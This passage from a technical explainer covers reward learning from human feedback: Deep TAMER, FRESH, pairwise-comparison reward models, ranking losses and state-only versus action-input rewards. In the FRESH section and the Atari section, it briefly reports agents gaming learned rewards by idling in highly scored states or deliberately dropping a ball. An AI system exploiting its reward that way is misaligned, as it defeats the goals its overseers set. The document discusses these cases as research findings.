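If the network gives "bowl" a probability of 0.4, the loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.92 for a "good" label and 0.51 for a "bad" one. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a "good" label but 2.3 for a "bad" one, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

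In Deep TAMER, a score for "bowl" changes the other predictions only as a side effect of shared weights. In FRESH, the other predictions must change, because any probability that "bowl" loses goes to the other actions. This is useful because a trainer who rejects one action also gives a little information about the others. With four actions, a "bad" label still leaves three candidates, which is less informative than a "good" label that identifies one. Xiao and colleagues received only about one "good" label for every five "bad" ones.

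The probabilities rest on the assumption that exactly one action is best in each state, but the trainer never confirms this. A trainer who labels an action "good" may only mean that it is acceptable. If "up" and "do nothing" are both acceptable in some state and receive equal numbers of "good" labels, the loss is lowest when each has a probability of 0.5, and the network ranks one above the other only by chance.

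FRESH's outputs also cannot represent every action as bad, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Deep TAMER can predict −1 for all four actions. Separate heads in FRESH partly make up for this by predicting, from the same encoded image, the probability that the state itself is good. These heads are trained on labels that the trainer gives to states.

### Turning the labels into a bonus

FRESH does not act on these predictions directly. It trains a Q-network with Double DQN on the reward

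r = game reward + 0.2 × action bonus + 0.1 × state bonus

The action bonus is 1 if the agent took the action that the network ranks first, and 0 otherwise. The state bonus is 1 if the network predicts that the next state is good. Both bonuses also require the network to be confident enough. This discards a lot of information, since a top-ranked action with a probability of 0.95 earns the same bonus as one with 0.4. But a mistaken label can do only limited damage, because the agent still receives the game's own reward.

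A bonus that is never negative gives the agent an incentive to keep collecting it forever. At a discount factor of 0.99, earning the full 0.3 on every step gives a return of 0.3 / (1 − 0.99) = 30. Xiao and colleagues clipped the game's own reward to at most 1 per step, so the agent could do well by staying in states the network scored highly, much as the badly rewarded cleaning robot stepped back and forth in front of its dock. To prevent this, they penalized the agent whenever the screen barely changed from one step to the next. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes related failures in versions of TAMER that look beyond the immediate feedback. People tend to give more praise than criticism, and these agents learn to exploit that imbalance.

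### A confidence measure that depends on numbering

FRESH estimates confidence using ten action heads, each trained on a different random sample of the labels. Their average gives the prediction, and their disagreement is meant to show how far to trust it. Xiao and colleagues calculate confidence as 1 minus the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the action numbers that the ten heads rank first. In the main experiments, the agent could earn the action bonus only if this confidence was above 0, meaning the standard deviation was below 1.

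Action numbers are a problem because they are only names. For example, the program might number the bowling actions 0 for doing nothing, 1 for up, 2 for down and 3 for bowling.

| Choices of the ten heads | Standard deviation | Confidence | Bonus allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 do nothing, 5 up | 0.53 | 0.47 | Yes |
| 8 do nothing, 2 bowl | 1.26 | −0.26 | No |

An even split among the heads passes the confidence test, but agreement among eight heads out of ten fails it. Swapping the action numbers of "up" and "bowl" would reverse both results without changing the network or the game. In Skiing, the other game Xiao and colleagues used, the actions are doing nothing, left and right. If left and right have neighbouring numbers, heads that are evenly divided about which way to turn still pass the test.

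The flaw probably did little harm in bowling, where about 97% of the predictions passed the threshold. It would matter more with 18 actions or a stricter threshold. Counting how many heads agree would avoid it.

### Scores in Bowling and Skiing

Xiao and colleagues started with 500 labels for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing, all on recordings of random play, and collected more as the agent improved. Over five runs, FRESH averaged 187 in Bowling, 21% above a human expert's score, and −4,400 in Skiing, about the same as an expert's. (Skiing scores are negative because the game penalises time and missed gates.) They also varied the kinds of feedback and the number of heads, but only in Bowling.

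One of their comparisons holds the network and the labels fixed, and tests the complete system against an agent that always takes the action the feedback network ranks first. This agent plays much as Deep TAMER does. The complete system did better in Skiing, which supports training a policy on the game's reward plus a bonus, rather than following the feedback network's ranking directly, at least in a game where the trainer's labels are an imperfect guide.

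The Bowling results provide almost no evidence about whether probabilities are better outputs than predicted scores. Xiao and colleagues put Deep TAMER's average at around 180, only 7 points behind FRESH, and the two systems also differ in their labels, loss, encoder and use of the game's reward.

Both teams chose Bowling because reinforcement learning did badly at it at the time, but newer methods do well. *Agent57* (2020) and *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which introduced the MEME method, report higher scores in both games without human feedback. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) reports a Bowling score of 265, five points below the maximum.

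| Player | Human feedback | Bowling | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN, as Xiao and colleagues report it | None | 70.5 | – |
| Deep TAMER, as Xiao and colleagues report it | Scores | about 180 | – |
| FRESH | Good and bad labels | 187 | −4,400 |
| Average human, in *Agent57* | – | 161 | −4,337 |
| Agent57 | None | 251 | −4,203 |
| MEME | None | 262 | −3,402 |

Deep TAMER's remaining advantage is speed. Its trainers needed 15 minutes, while MEME's scores in the table took 200 million frames, or more than 900 hours of play at the Atari's 60 frames a second.

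## One score per time step, trained from comparisons of clips

Deep TAMER and FRESH both learn from judgements of individual actions, although Deep TAMER has to estimate which actions the trainer was judging. A choice between two clips is even less specific, since it can cover 50 steps without singling any out. Christiano and colleagues still use such choices to train a network that scores every step separately, because a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward at every step.

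### From two sums to a probability

The network scores each step in both clips, and the program adds up the scores for each clip. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons, then turns the two sums into a probability. If the sums are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

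where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the gap between the sums matters. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

Suppose each clip has three steps. The network scores the steps in clip 1 at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, which sum to 1.2, and the steps in clip 2 at 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is P = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73.

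The loss is the *cross-entropy*, which for a single choice is −log of the probability that the network gave to the clip the person picked. Here the loss is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, so its loss is the average, 0.81. The loss for a tie is lowest when the two sums are equal.

People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which changes the probability in the example to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71. The adjustment matters most when the gap is large. With a gap of 10, one mistake would produce a loss of 10 under the plain formula, but the adjustment keeps the probability of every answer at or above 0.05, so the loss cannot exceed 3.

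### Every step in a clip gets the same error

If the person picks clip 1 in the example, raising any one of its three scores by a small amount d lowers the loss by 0.27d under the plain formula, and raising any score in clip 2 by d increases the loss by the same amount. The figure of 0.27 is 1 − 0.73, the probability that the network gave to the person picking clip 2. It is the same for every step because each score affects the loss only through its clip's sum. Allowing for random answers reduces the figure to 0.25, but it is still the same for every step.

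If the cleaning robot spins on the spot and then docks, and the person prefers that clip because of the docking, training raises the score for the spin as much as the score for the docking. Only other comparisons can separate the two scores, because spinning also appears in rejected clips, where training lowers its score, while docking appears mostly in preferred ones.

Deep TAMER averages similarly, but its loss pulls every step in the window towards the same number. The Bradley–Terry loss has no target for a single step. Once docking has a high score, the spin can have a low one without increasing the loss, as long as the sum still predicts the choice. In this respect, training from comparisons is closer to the original TAMER, which also fitted a sum.

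### The offset that comparisons leave open

Adding 2 to every score in the example raises both sums by 6. The gap is still 1, so the prediction and the loss do not change. In general, adding a constant c to every score adds Lc to the sum for a clip of L steps. This cancels when the two clips have the same length, so comparisons of such clips cannot determine c.

The constant is harmless if every run lasts equally long, because it adds the same amount to the return of every policy. It can change which policy is best if the agent's behaviour decides when a run ends. The cleaning robot in the top left corner gets a return of 9 for going straight to the dock and 0 for wandering forever. If we add 2 to every reward, the return for docking becomes 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8 and the return for wandering forever becomes 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. Both versions of the reward fit the comparisons equally well, but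 the best policy under the version with the added 2 never docks.

Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards so that they averaged zero. They also removed endings that depended on behaviour. When a robot fell over, they applied a penalty instead of ending the run, and they hid the end of each game from the Atari agents. They did this because such endings reveal information about the task, but it also makes a constant offset in the rewards much less of a problem.

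*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that comparisons can determine the reward of every possible step, including the offset. The proof assumes unlimited data, people who choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, and comparisons of stretches of every length, including empty ones. Comparing only complete runs determines less about the reward than comparing clips, because reward can then shift earlier or later within a run, as it does through the h network in MORAL. This need not matter for the agent. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) points out that the best policy depends only on the returns of whole sequences, and comparisons of whole sequences determine those returns up to a constant.

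### What determines the scale

Unlike adding a constant, doubling every score changes the prediction. The gap in the example grows from 1 to 2, and the predicted probability rises from 0.73 to 0.88. The loss is therefore lowest at a particular scale, which depends on how consistently people choose. The best gap is 1 if they prefer clip 1 in 73% of such cases, and 2.9 if they prefer it in 95%. Two groups with the same tastes can produce rewards of different sizes just because one group is more careful.

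If the judge never errs, the scores have no best scale. Once the network ranks every pair correctly, doubling its scores always lowers the loss, so the loss alone would make the scores grow without limit. In practice, their size depends on when training stops and on *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights that discourages the network from fitting its examples too closely. Christiano and colleagues set aside some of the comparisons and adjust the penalty so that the loss on these is between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest.

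How often people choose the worse clip shows how close the two clips are. If they always chose the better one, their choices would show only the order. Because the networks are trained from comparisons, a reward of 3 from one network cannot be compared with a reward of 3 from another. Christiano and colleagues rescale the predictions to a fixed standard deviation before the agent uses them.

### A small network for robots and a larger one for Atari

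| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Observation and action | Four latest screen images, no action |
| Hidden layers | Two layers of 64 units | Four convolutional layers, then 64 units |
| Output | One score | One score |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds, 15 to 60 steps | 1.7 seconds, 25 steps |
| Human comparisons | 700 | 5,500 |
| Standard deviation after rescaling | 1 | 0.05 |

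The robot network is an action-input network. If the observation and action together contain 20 numbers, it has 5,569 weights and biases. The Atari network is observation-only. Its *convolutional* layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, so the same weights can detect a ball anywhere on the screen. Each of these layers has 16 filters, which are 7 pixels wide in the first layer and 3 pixels wide in the last two. If the filters stay within the edges of the image, the network has roughly 65,000 weights and biases, more than three quarters of them in the layer of 64 units.

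Human comparisons train all of these weights, not just the last layers as in Deep TAMER. That may be one reason the Atari games needed so many more judgements than the robot tasks. But the robot tasks were also easier to learn from, because their true rewards are simple functions of positions, distances and velocities. Christiano and colleagues say a simpler model would have been enough for these tasks.

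Only one of the two networks takes the action as input, but the tasks, the number of comparisons and nearly everything else also differ, so their results provide no evidence about whether to include the action. The 2018 Atari study tested this directly.

### How many comparisons were enough

To see how performance depends on the amount of feedback, Christiano and colleagues also used a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, the program made 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons. With 1,400, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be easier to learn from because it also rewards behaviour that usually comes just before a true reward.

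Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to just as useful, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where people did better than the program. People had been instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a helpful hint.

In the Atari games, training on 3,300 of the program's answers matched or nearly matched training on the true score in BeamRider and Pong. Agents in Seaquest and Qbert learned more slowly but eventually came close, and those in Space Invaders and Breakout never reached that level. Agents trained on human answers often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer answers from the program. In the driving game Enduro, people gave credit for getting closer to other cars as well as for passing them, and the agent trained on their answers beat one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's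 own score.

Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, while the results with feedback from the program are averages of five runs for the robot tasks and three for Atari. So a difference in results between human and program feedback on any one task could easily be due to chance.

### Clips, single frames and totals

Christiano and colleagues also tried comparing single frames on the robot tasks, but they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results as with clips. Longer clips helped more per comparison but less per frame, so the best length depends on how long people take to judge. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length, and Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips for which this was true.

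This test uses the same network but different data. 700 comparisons of single frames cover 1,400 time steps, while 700 comparisons of clips cover between 21,000 and 84,000. The test in which training on true totals did worse than training on comparisons on the robot tasks also used the same network and changed only the labels and the loss.

Summing the scores assumes that people judge a clip by adding up what happens in it. The instructions encouraged this by telling people to consider only events visible in the clip and to ignore how many lives the agent had left. Some rules that seem to be about the whole clip also fit a sum. For a robot arm reaching for a dot, people were told to prefer a constant middling distance to being near for half the clip and far for the other half. Scoring each step as minus the squared distance produces this preference. A constant distance of 2 averages −4 per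 step, while a distance of 0 for half the clip and 4 for the other half averages −8.

The sum of a clip's scores does not account for what is likely to happen after the clip ends. *SP3O* (2026), which trains a policy from comparisons without a reward model, notes that people may prefer one of two clips with equal totals because it ends in a better position. Regret, a measure of how far behaviour falls short of the best available, is one attempt to account for such choices.

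### Per-action outputs can learn from comparisons too

The Bradley–Terry loss can also train a per-action-output network. For each clip, the program adds up the outputs for the actions taken at each step. Suppose the cleaning robot starts in the top left corner in both clips. In clip 1 it moves right twice and docks, and in clip 2 it moves down and then right. The person picks clip 1, a choice to which the network had given a probability of 0.73.

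| Clip and step | Up | Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1, first step | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Clip 1, second step | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Clip 2, first step | 0 | +0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Clip 2, second step | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.27 |

The entries show how the loss changes as each output rises, so training raises the outputs with negative entries and lowers those with positive ones. "Up" and "left" receive no error and, as in Deep TAMER, change only through the shared layers. "Right" receives both positive and negative errors, but for different squares, so the network has to use the state to correct both.

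A single-output network can also be trained on scores given to clips. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* trains the same six-layer design on either ratings or comparisons. For ratings from 1 to 10, training reduces the squared difference between the rating and the sum of the step scores, and for comparisons it uses the cross-entropy. Across ten simulated tasks, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons. The feedback came from a program, so these results do not show which kind people give more reliably. Ratings with a fixed range avoid the wide variation in size that probably made raw totals hard to predict.

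The kind of judgement and the shape of the network are therefore separate choices, although Deep TAMER and Christiano and colleagues' system differ in both. Christiano and colleagues did not test one output design against another. The survey by Yu and colleagues sorts reward models by where the reward comes from, what drives the agent and how the model learns, but not by network shape.

### Ranking several clips

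Most later changes to the method concern the labels and the loss. For example, *UBP2* (2026) still trains a network to score one state and action at a time, and still sums the scores over clips of equal length.

Building a ranked list is one way to get more training pairs from each judgement. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) builds one from ordinary comparisons. To place a new clip in a list of seven, a person compares it with the middle clip, then with the middle clip of the half it belongs in, and so on. This takes at most three comparisons, and the clip's place implies how it compares with all seven. In the paper's experiments, each judgement produced about 11 pairs on average. The drawback is less variety, because each judgement introduces about half a new clip, compared with two when people judge separate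 pairs.

They also removed the exponential from the Bradley–Terry formula and kept every score positive, so that P = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂). This swaps the two ambiguities, so doubling every score now changes no prediction, while adding a constant to every score does. If the scores in the two clips sum to 1.2 and 0.2, P is 0.86. Adding 2 to the score at each of the three steps in both clips changes P to 7.2 / 13.4 = 0.54.

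Choi and colleagues tested the two changes separately on simulated robot-arm tasks, using 500 comparisons. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Formula | Data | Closing a box | Pulling a lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Separate pairs | 10% | 51% |
| Exponential | Ranked lists | 23% | 58% |
| Linear | Separate pairs | 11% | 70% |
| Linear | Ranked lists | 52% | 96% |

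Together, the formula and the lists raised success at closing a box fivefold without changing the network's inputs or its number of outputs.

A judge can also rank several items at once. The *Plackett–Luce model* extends the Bradley–Terry formula by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best item, then the best of those remaining, and so on. If three items have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of picking the first is e² / (e² + e + 1) = 0.67, and the probability of then picking the second over the third is 0.73, so the ranking has a probability of 0.49. Alternatively, a program can split the ranking into its three pairs and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to each.

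Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, compared these two losses using the same network and rankings of three, four or five images. They ran each version five times on three robot-arm tasks. The largest difference was in pressing a button with rankings of five, where the arm succeeded 26% of the time with Plackett–Luce and 7% with the split pairs. None of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Choi and colleagues found that the pairwise loss did better in most cases. Rankings seem to be useful mainly because they provide extra pairs, and even those did not reliably help in Katkuri and colleagues' experiments. In opening a drawer, the arm succeeded 89% of the time with plain pairs, as often as with the best version using rankings.

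### Giving some steps more weight

Other work addresses the problem that every step in a clip receives the same error. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) plotted the rewards that a standard network had learned for closing a box. The learned rewards were almost flat within each clip, while the true reward varied. They argue that the loss stops pushing the clips apart once the preferred one has the higher sum. In fact the push only fades, from 0.5 per step when the sums are equal to 0.27 when they differ by 1 and 0.05 when they differ by 3. But a network can reach a low loss by slightly raising the score of every step in a preferred clip, and when there are few comparisons, little in the training data favors any other solution.

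Gao and colleagues replaced the plain sum with one that gives more weight to steps resembling a step in an expert demonstration. A step with a weight of 0.6 has an error of 0.6 × 0.27 instead of 0.27, so training concentrates on the steps that probably mattered. With 100 comparisons, success at closing a box rose from 1.6% with the plain sum to 46.8% with the weighted one. With 200, success on a sweeping task rose from 23% to 75%. Part of the gain may come from extra information, because the weighted version had one demonstration that the standard version did not.

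The weights can also come from a separate model. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) estimates each state's importance from a model that predicts what happens next, and encourages rewards in proportion to that importance. *CoRe* (2026) gets a weight for each frame from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. In all of these methods, the reward network still scores individual steps.

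### A vision-language model as judge

Vision-language models can also make the comparisons. The model receives two images and a description of the goal, and picks the image that is closer to the goal. People then don't have to label the pairs, but the accuracy of the labels depends on the model. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 100 pairs of images for each task. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in December 2024, picked the correct image 70% to 91% of the time, depending on the task, while several smaller models did no better than chance on many tasks. Chen and colleagues used single images because they considered the models less reliable on video.

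When single images are compared instead of clips, each sum in the Bradley–Terry formula has one term, but the loss and the basic network stay the same. Katkuri and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. Their reward network was much like the Atari network of 2017, with four convolutional layers, a single output and no action as input.

After training, the score can also be used as a potential, like h in MORAL, so that the agent gains reward for moving to a higher-scoring state. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does this with a network trained in the usual way on pairs of images. The undetermined offset then has little effect, because adding c to every score changes each step's reward by only (γ − 1)c, which is −0.02 when c is 2 and γ is 0.99.

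Chen and colleagues added a second network for tasks where a single-image score cannot track progress. In their example, an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring. If a higher score means progress, each position must score higher than the one before it, which is impossible once the agent gets back to where it started. The second network reads the current observation and one from 16 steps earlier, and predicts which the judge would prefer. The agent's reward is the average of the ordinary single-image score and a progress score, which is 1 for clear progress, −1 for clear regression and 0 otherwise.

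This system and RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses only single-image scores, both succeeded every time on six simpler tasks. On four Minecraft tasks, the new system did better, with success at milking a cow rising from 50% to 95%, though each figure comes from only three training runs. Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the second network with the difference between two single-image scores, which worked less well. Both versions learned from the same kind of labels, so this test comes closer than most to isolating the effect of the network's input.

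## Whether the action belongs in the input

Christiano and colleagues gave the action to only one of their two reward networks. They describe including or omitting the action as an assumption about what the reward depends on. Which choice is better depends mostly on what the person was judging and how the agent will use the scores.

### What a judge can see

The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because a person watching a clip cannot see torque, but their reward network still took the torques as input.

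Including the action in the input can do harm even when the action is uninformative. Suppose the cleaning robot starts every clip in the top left corner, and the person prefers the clips in which it docks. Most of those clips contain two moves to the right, so a network that reads the action can fit the comparisons by scoring "right" highly everywhere. In the bottom right corner, that reward favours driving into the wall over moving up to the dock. An observation-only network cannot learn this shortcut, though it can learn others, such as giving every square in the top row a high score. The risk comes more from the misleading pattern than from the size of the network, which a one-hot code for four actions barely changes.

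### When the environment changes

Leaving out the action may also help a learned reward keep working after a change in the environment's *dynamics*, the rules that determine which state follows each action. The main argument for this comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations instead of scores or comparisons. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, which trains a reward network alongside a policy. AIRL trains a classifier built from the two to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's, and trains the policy to produce steps that the classifier classifies as the expert's.

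Fu and colleagues show that a reward network with unrestricted access to the state and action predicts the expert's *advantage* after perfect training. The advantage is the action's expected return minus the policy's expected return in that state. For an expert that always takes a shortest route to the dock, the top left corner has a value of 9, so moving right has an advantage of 9 − 9 = 0 and moving down has an advantage of 7.29 − 9 = −1.71.

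These numbers work well as rewards until somebody puts a sofa between the top left corner and the square to its right. Moving right now leaves the robot where it is, but the network still gives that move a reward of 0. The open route begins with a move down, which earns -1.71, and every later step on it earns 0. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore to push against the sofa forever. With a reward of 10 at the dock and 0 everywhere else, the robot would instead go around the sofa in four moves, for a return of 7.29.

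The cause is a known ambiguity in rewards. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so demonstrations of that policy can't show whether the reward includes this term. An r(s,a) network can learn the term as part of the reward because, under fixed dynamics, the state and action determine s′. If the dynamics change, the network still adds the term for the old next state. In the example, the 0 for "right" is correct only if the robot reaches the next square.

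Fu and colleagues prove two results for tasks in which the true reward depends only on the state. If the learned reward also depends only on the state and produces the best policy in the training environment, it will produce the best policy under any other dynamics. Conversely, a learned reward that produces the best policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state.

The first result also needs a condition on the training environment. Call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. A chain of links must connect every pair of states. The cleaning robot meets this condition because driving into a wall leaves it where it is. If every move took it to a neighbouring square, the squares would split into two unlinked groups, like the colours of a chessboard, and the proof would not apply.

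*f-IRL* (2020), a later method that also learns from demonstrations, uses the same argument for its state-only rewards and reports that behaviour transferred when the dynamics changed. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that AIRL recovers the true reward, up to a constant, when that reward depends only on the state. This assumption is demanding, and it fails for the owner who minds damage to one wall but not the other.

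### Testing state-only rewards

Fu and colleagues first tested the idea on random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for taking any action in one particular state. The state-only network recovered this reward, while the network that also took the action as input learned something close to the advantage. After they changed the dynamics, the state-only reward still produced the best policy, while the action-dependent reward produced one only slightly better than random.

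*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* trained rewards on simulated robotics tasks and then used them to train new agents. One test moved the walls of a maze, so that an agent that had learned to go around on the left now had to go around on the right. Another shrank and disabled two legs of a four-legged robot called Ant. The table gives average scores over five runs, where higher is better. The last column is for a two-legged runner whose dynamics did not change.

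| Reward | Maze, walls moved | Ant, two legs disabled | Half-Cheetah, no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 | 891.9 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 | 1,811.2 |

In the maze, the reward that included the action encouraged the agent to follow its old path into a wall, while the state-only reward did almost as well as the true reward. On the damaged Ant, the state-only reward led the robot to move in a new way, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. Because the method stayed the same, these comparisons come close to isolating the effect of the action input.

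The last column shows that leaving out the action can lower the score. On Half-Cheetah, the state-only reward scored less than half as much as the reward that included the action, though it was only slightly worse on the undamaged Ant and on a swimming robot. Fu and colleagues do not explain the drop, but they note that a reward shaped by the dynamics can speed up learning in the original environment. This makes sense, because an advantage measures how good the agent's action was at every step. A state-only reward also cannot represent a penalty for torque.

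Leaving out the action does not guarantee that a reward will transfer. Fu and colleagues also left it out of GAN-GCL, an earlier method that classifies whole runs instead of single steps, and the maze score was −41.8 without the action and −40.2 with it. Transfer also depends on which part of the network is used to train new agents. AIRL's full network has the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). Fu and colleagues trained new agents on g alone, because h is meant to absorb the terms that depend on the dynamics. Peschl and colleagues used the whole expression and found that training a new agent on it lowered performance, even though it does not take the action as input.

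It is unclear how far these results apply to human judgements, because the expert in Fu and colleagues' experiments was a program trained on the true reward. A person who approves of moving right from the corner is judging something close to an advantage, so a network trained on such approval could fail in the same way once the sofa is there. But people can also put their ideas about how to play into a reward that ignores actions. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, judges of Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The observation-only network learned this preference, and its reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

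### When the person is judging the act

The strongest reason to include the action is that the person giving feedback may be judging the action itself. For example, an owner might forbid a cleaning robot to hit a particular wall, but the robot's camera cannot show which wall it hit.

The reward model also needs the action as an input when the feedback is about actions. Suppose a trainer scores moving right from the top left corner as 1 and moving down as −1. A network given only the observation then has two targets for the same input. Squared error is lowest when the network predicts their average, 0, so it learns nothing about which move was better.

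The system could instead attach each score to the square the robot reaches. The robot would then get −1 for reaching the square below the corner, whichever direction it came from. Moving up into that square from the bottom left corner is a step towards the dock, but it would get the same penalty as moving down into it, which is the move the trainer disapproved of.

A reward model can sometimes predict human judgements of how a robot moves without taking the action as input. If a person wants the robot to turn slowly, a few consecutive images will show how fast it turned. The action is necessary when the images are too far apart in time to show the movement, or when the person is judging a command that the robot failed to carry out.

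### Evidence from Atari and Bowling

In the Atari study, adding the action to the reward network "did not improve performance", and the paper lists this among several ideas that failed to produce significant gains. It includes no scores for the comparison and no description of how the action entered the network. The result directly concerns the input, but without scores readers cannot tell whether the action made no difference, helped in some games and hurt in others, or had an effect too small to detect over a few runs.

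The study's conditions also favoured leaving the action out. Most of the comparisons came from a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score, and the human judges had instructions to consider only visible outcomes. When a shot destroys an enemy, the network can reward the explosion in the next few images. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, a five-step delay reduces a reward's contribution to the return by only about 5%. Each clip lasted 25 steps, so the shot and the explosion usually fell within the same clip.

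The finding does not support the argument about overfitting either. The study used up to 6,800 comparisons and took several precautions against overfitting, including adding random noise to the images. It reported that including the action did not help, but not that it did harm.

FRESH provides evidence from a different kind of judgement. Xiao and colleagues collected separate labels for actions and states. An action label records whether the move was good in that situation, regardless of how good the situation was. A state label records whether the situation is promising for scoring future points. In Bowling, they trained the feedback network on action labels, state labels or both, reusing labels from earlier runs.

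With action labels alone, the agent still beat the human expert, though it learned slightly more slowly and averaged a slightly lower score than with both kinds of label. With state labels alone, it never reached a high score. The game's own reward could not make up for the missing action labels, partly because the points for knocking down all the pins arrive only at the end of the next turn.

This experiment does not isolate the action input, because both the labels and the predictions trained on them changed. FRESH also gives only half as large a bonus for reaching a good state as for taking a good action. A cleaner test would train two networks on the same labels and hide the action from one of them. The experiment does show that judgements of actions were more useful than judgements of states in this game, at least with these bonuses.

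The findings are compatible because the judgements contained different information. The Atari comparisons were about results visible on the screen, so the action could add little. FRESH's action labels were about the moves themselves, so the network needed an output for each move or another way to represent it. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, the network received the torques as input, but the judges could not see them. If the comparisons had come from a program that penalised torques, the network would have needed the action to learn the penalty.

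### Continuous actions

In the continuous version of Deep TAMER that Zhang and colleagues compared with GUIDE, the feedback network, F(s,a), predicts the score a person would give an action, and the *actor*, A(s), chooses the action. If the person gives a score of f, the losses are

- |F(s,a) − f| for the feedback network
- −F(s, A(s)) for the actor

The first loss trains the feedback network to predict the person's score. The second loss falls as the network's predicted score for the actor's action rises, so training moves the actor towards actions with higher predicted scores.

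For example, suppose that in some state the feedback network predicts F = 1 − (a − 0.6)², where a is a steering angle, and the actor currently chooses 0.2. The predicted score is 0.84 and its slope is 0.8, so a slightly larger angle would score higher. A step of 0.1 times the slope moves the angle to 0.28 and raises the prediction to 0.90. In practice, training adjusts the actor's weights to move its output in the direction given by the slope.

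The *Algorithm Example* in the documentation for CREW, the software platform that Zhang and colleagues used, adds the two losses together as |F − f| − F. Each term still has to train only its own network. If the whole sum trained the feedback network, every prediction at or above the person's score would give the same loss, so training would never correct an overestimate. For example, with a score of 0.5, predictions of 0.5 and 5 both give −0.5.

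The feedback network in this design must take the action as input. If it took only the state, changing the angle would not change the prediction, so the slope of the prediction with respect to the angle would be 0 everywhere and the actor would learn nothing.

GUIDE does not have this constraint. It trains its agent on the combined human and task reward with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. In DDPG, the actor learns from the gradient of a separate Q-network that takes the action as input, so the actor could learn even if the reward did not depend on the action. Zhang and colleagues still made the action an input to the network that learned to imitate each person's feedback and took over from that person after ten minutes.

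The action may have added little in the mazes. The agent chose a point and a simple planner drove it there, so later images showed much of what the action had been. Zhang and colleagues also treated a handwritten reward as an approximate upper limit on what GUIDE could achieve. That reward was based on how much of the maze the agent had explored and how far it was from its target, and neither quantity requires the action as an input. In their version of bowling, by contrast, a single action set the ball's starting position and steering for the entire roll. An image from before the roll could not show whether the person would like the roll, so a network would need either the action or images of the result.

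With the 15 trainers who did best on the cognitive tests, GUIDE's success rates in the mazes were up to 30% higher than those of DDPG without human feedback and up to 50% higher than those of continuous Deep TAMER. GUIDE also matched the ordinary reinforcement learning methods in half the training time. The comparison with DDPG shows the value of adding human feedback, but none of these comparisons tests the effect of including the action in the input.

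Ji and Chen later improved the labels for the same data. They trained a separate reward model for each of the 50 people, using three consecutive images and the corresponding actions as input. They then compared pairs of short stretches of behaviour by a vote of all 50 models, and trained a final model on the votes. Agents trained on its reward did better than GUIDE's in all three games, and in both mazes they also beat agents trained on a hand-written reward.

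Ji and Chen also trained one model on everyone's feedback without the vote. It did better than voting in bowling but worse in the mazes, they suggest because people judged similar behaviour in conflicting ways. They did not test any of these models without actions in the input.

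## Reward networks and value networks

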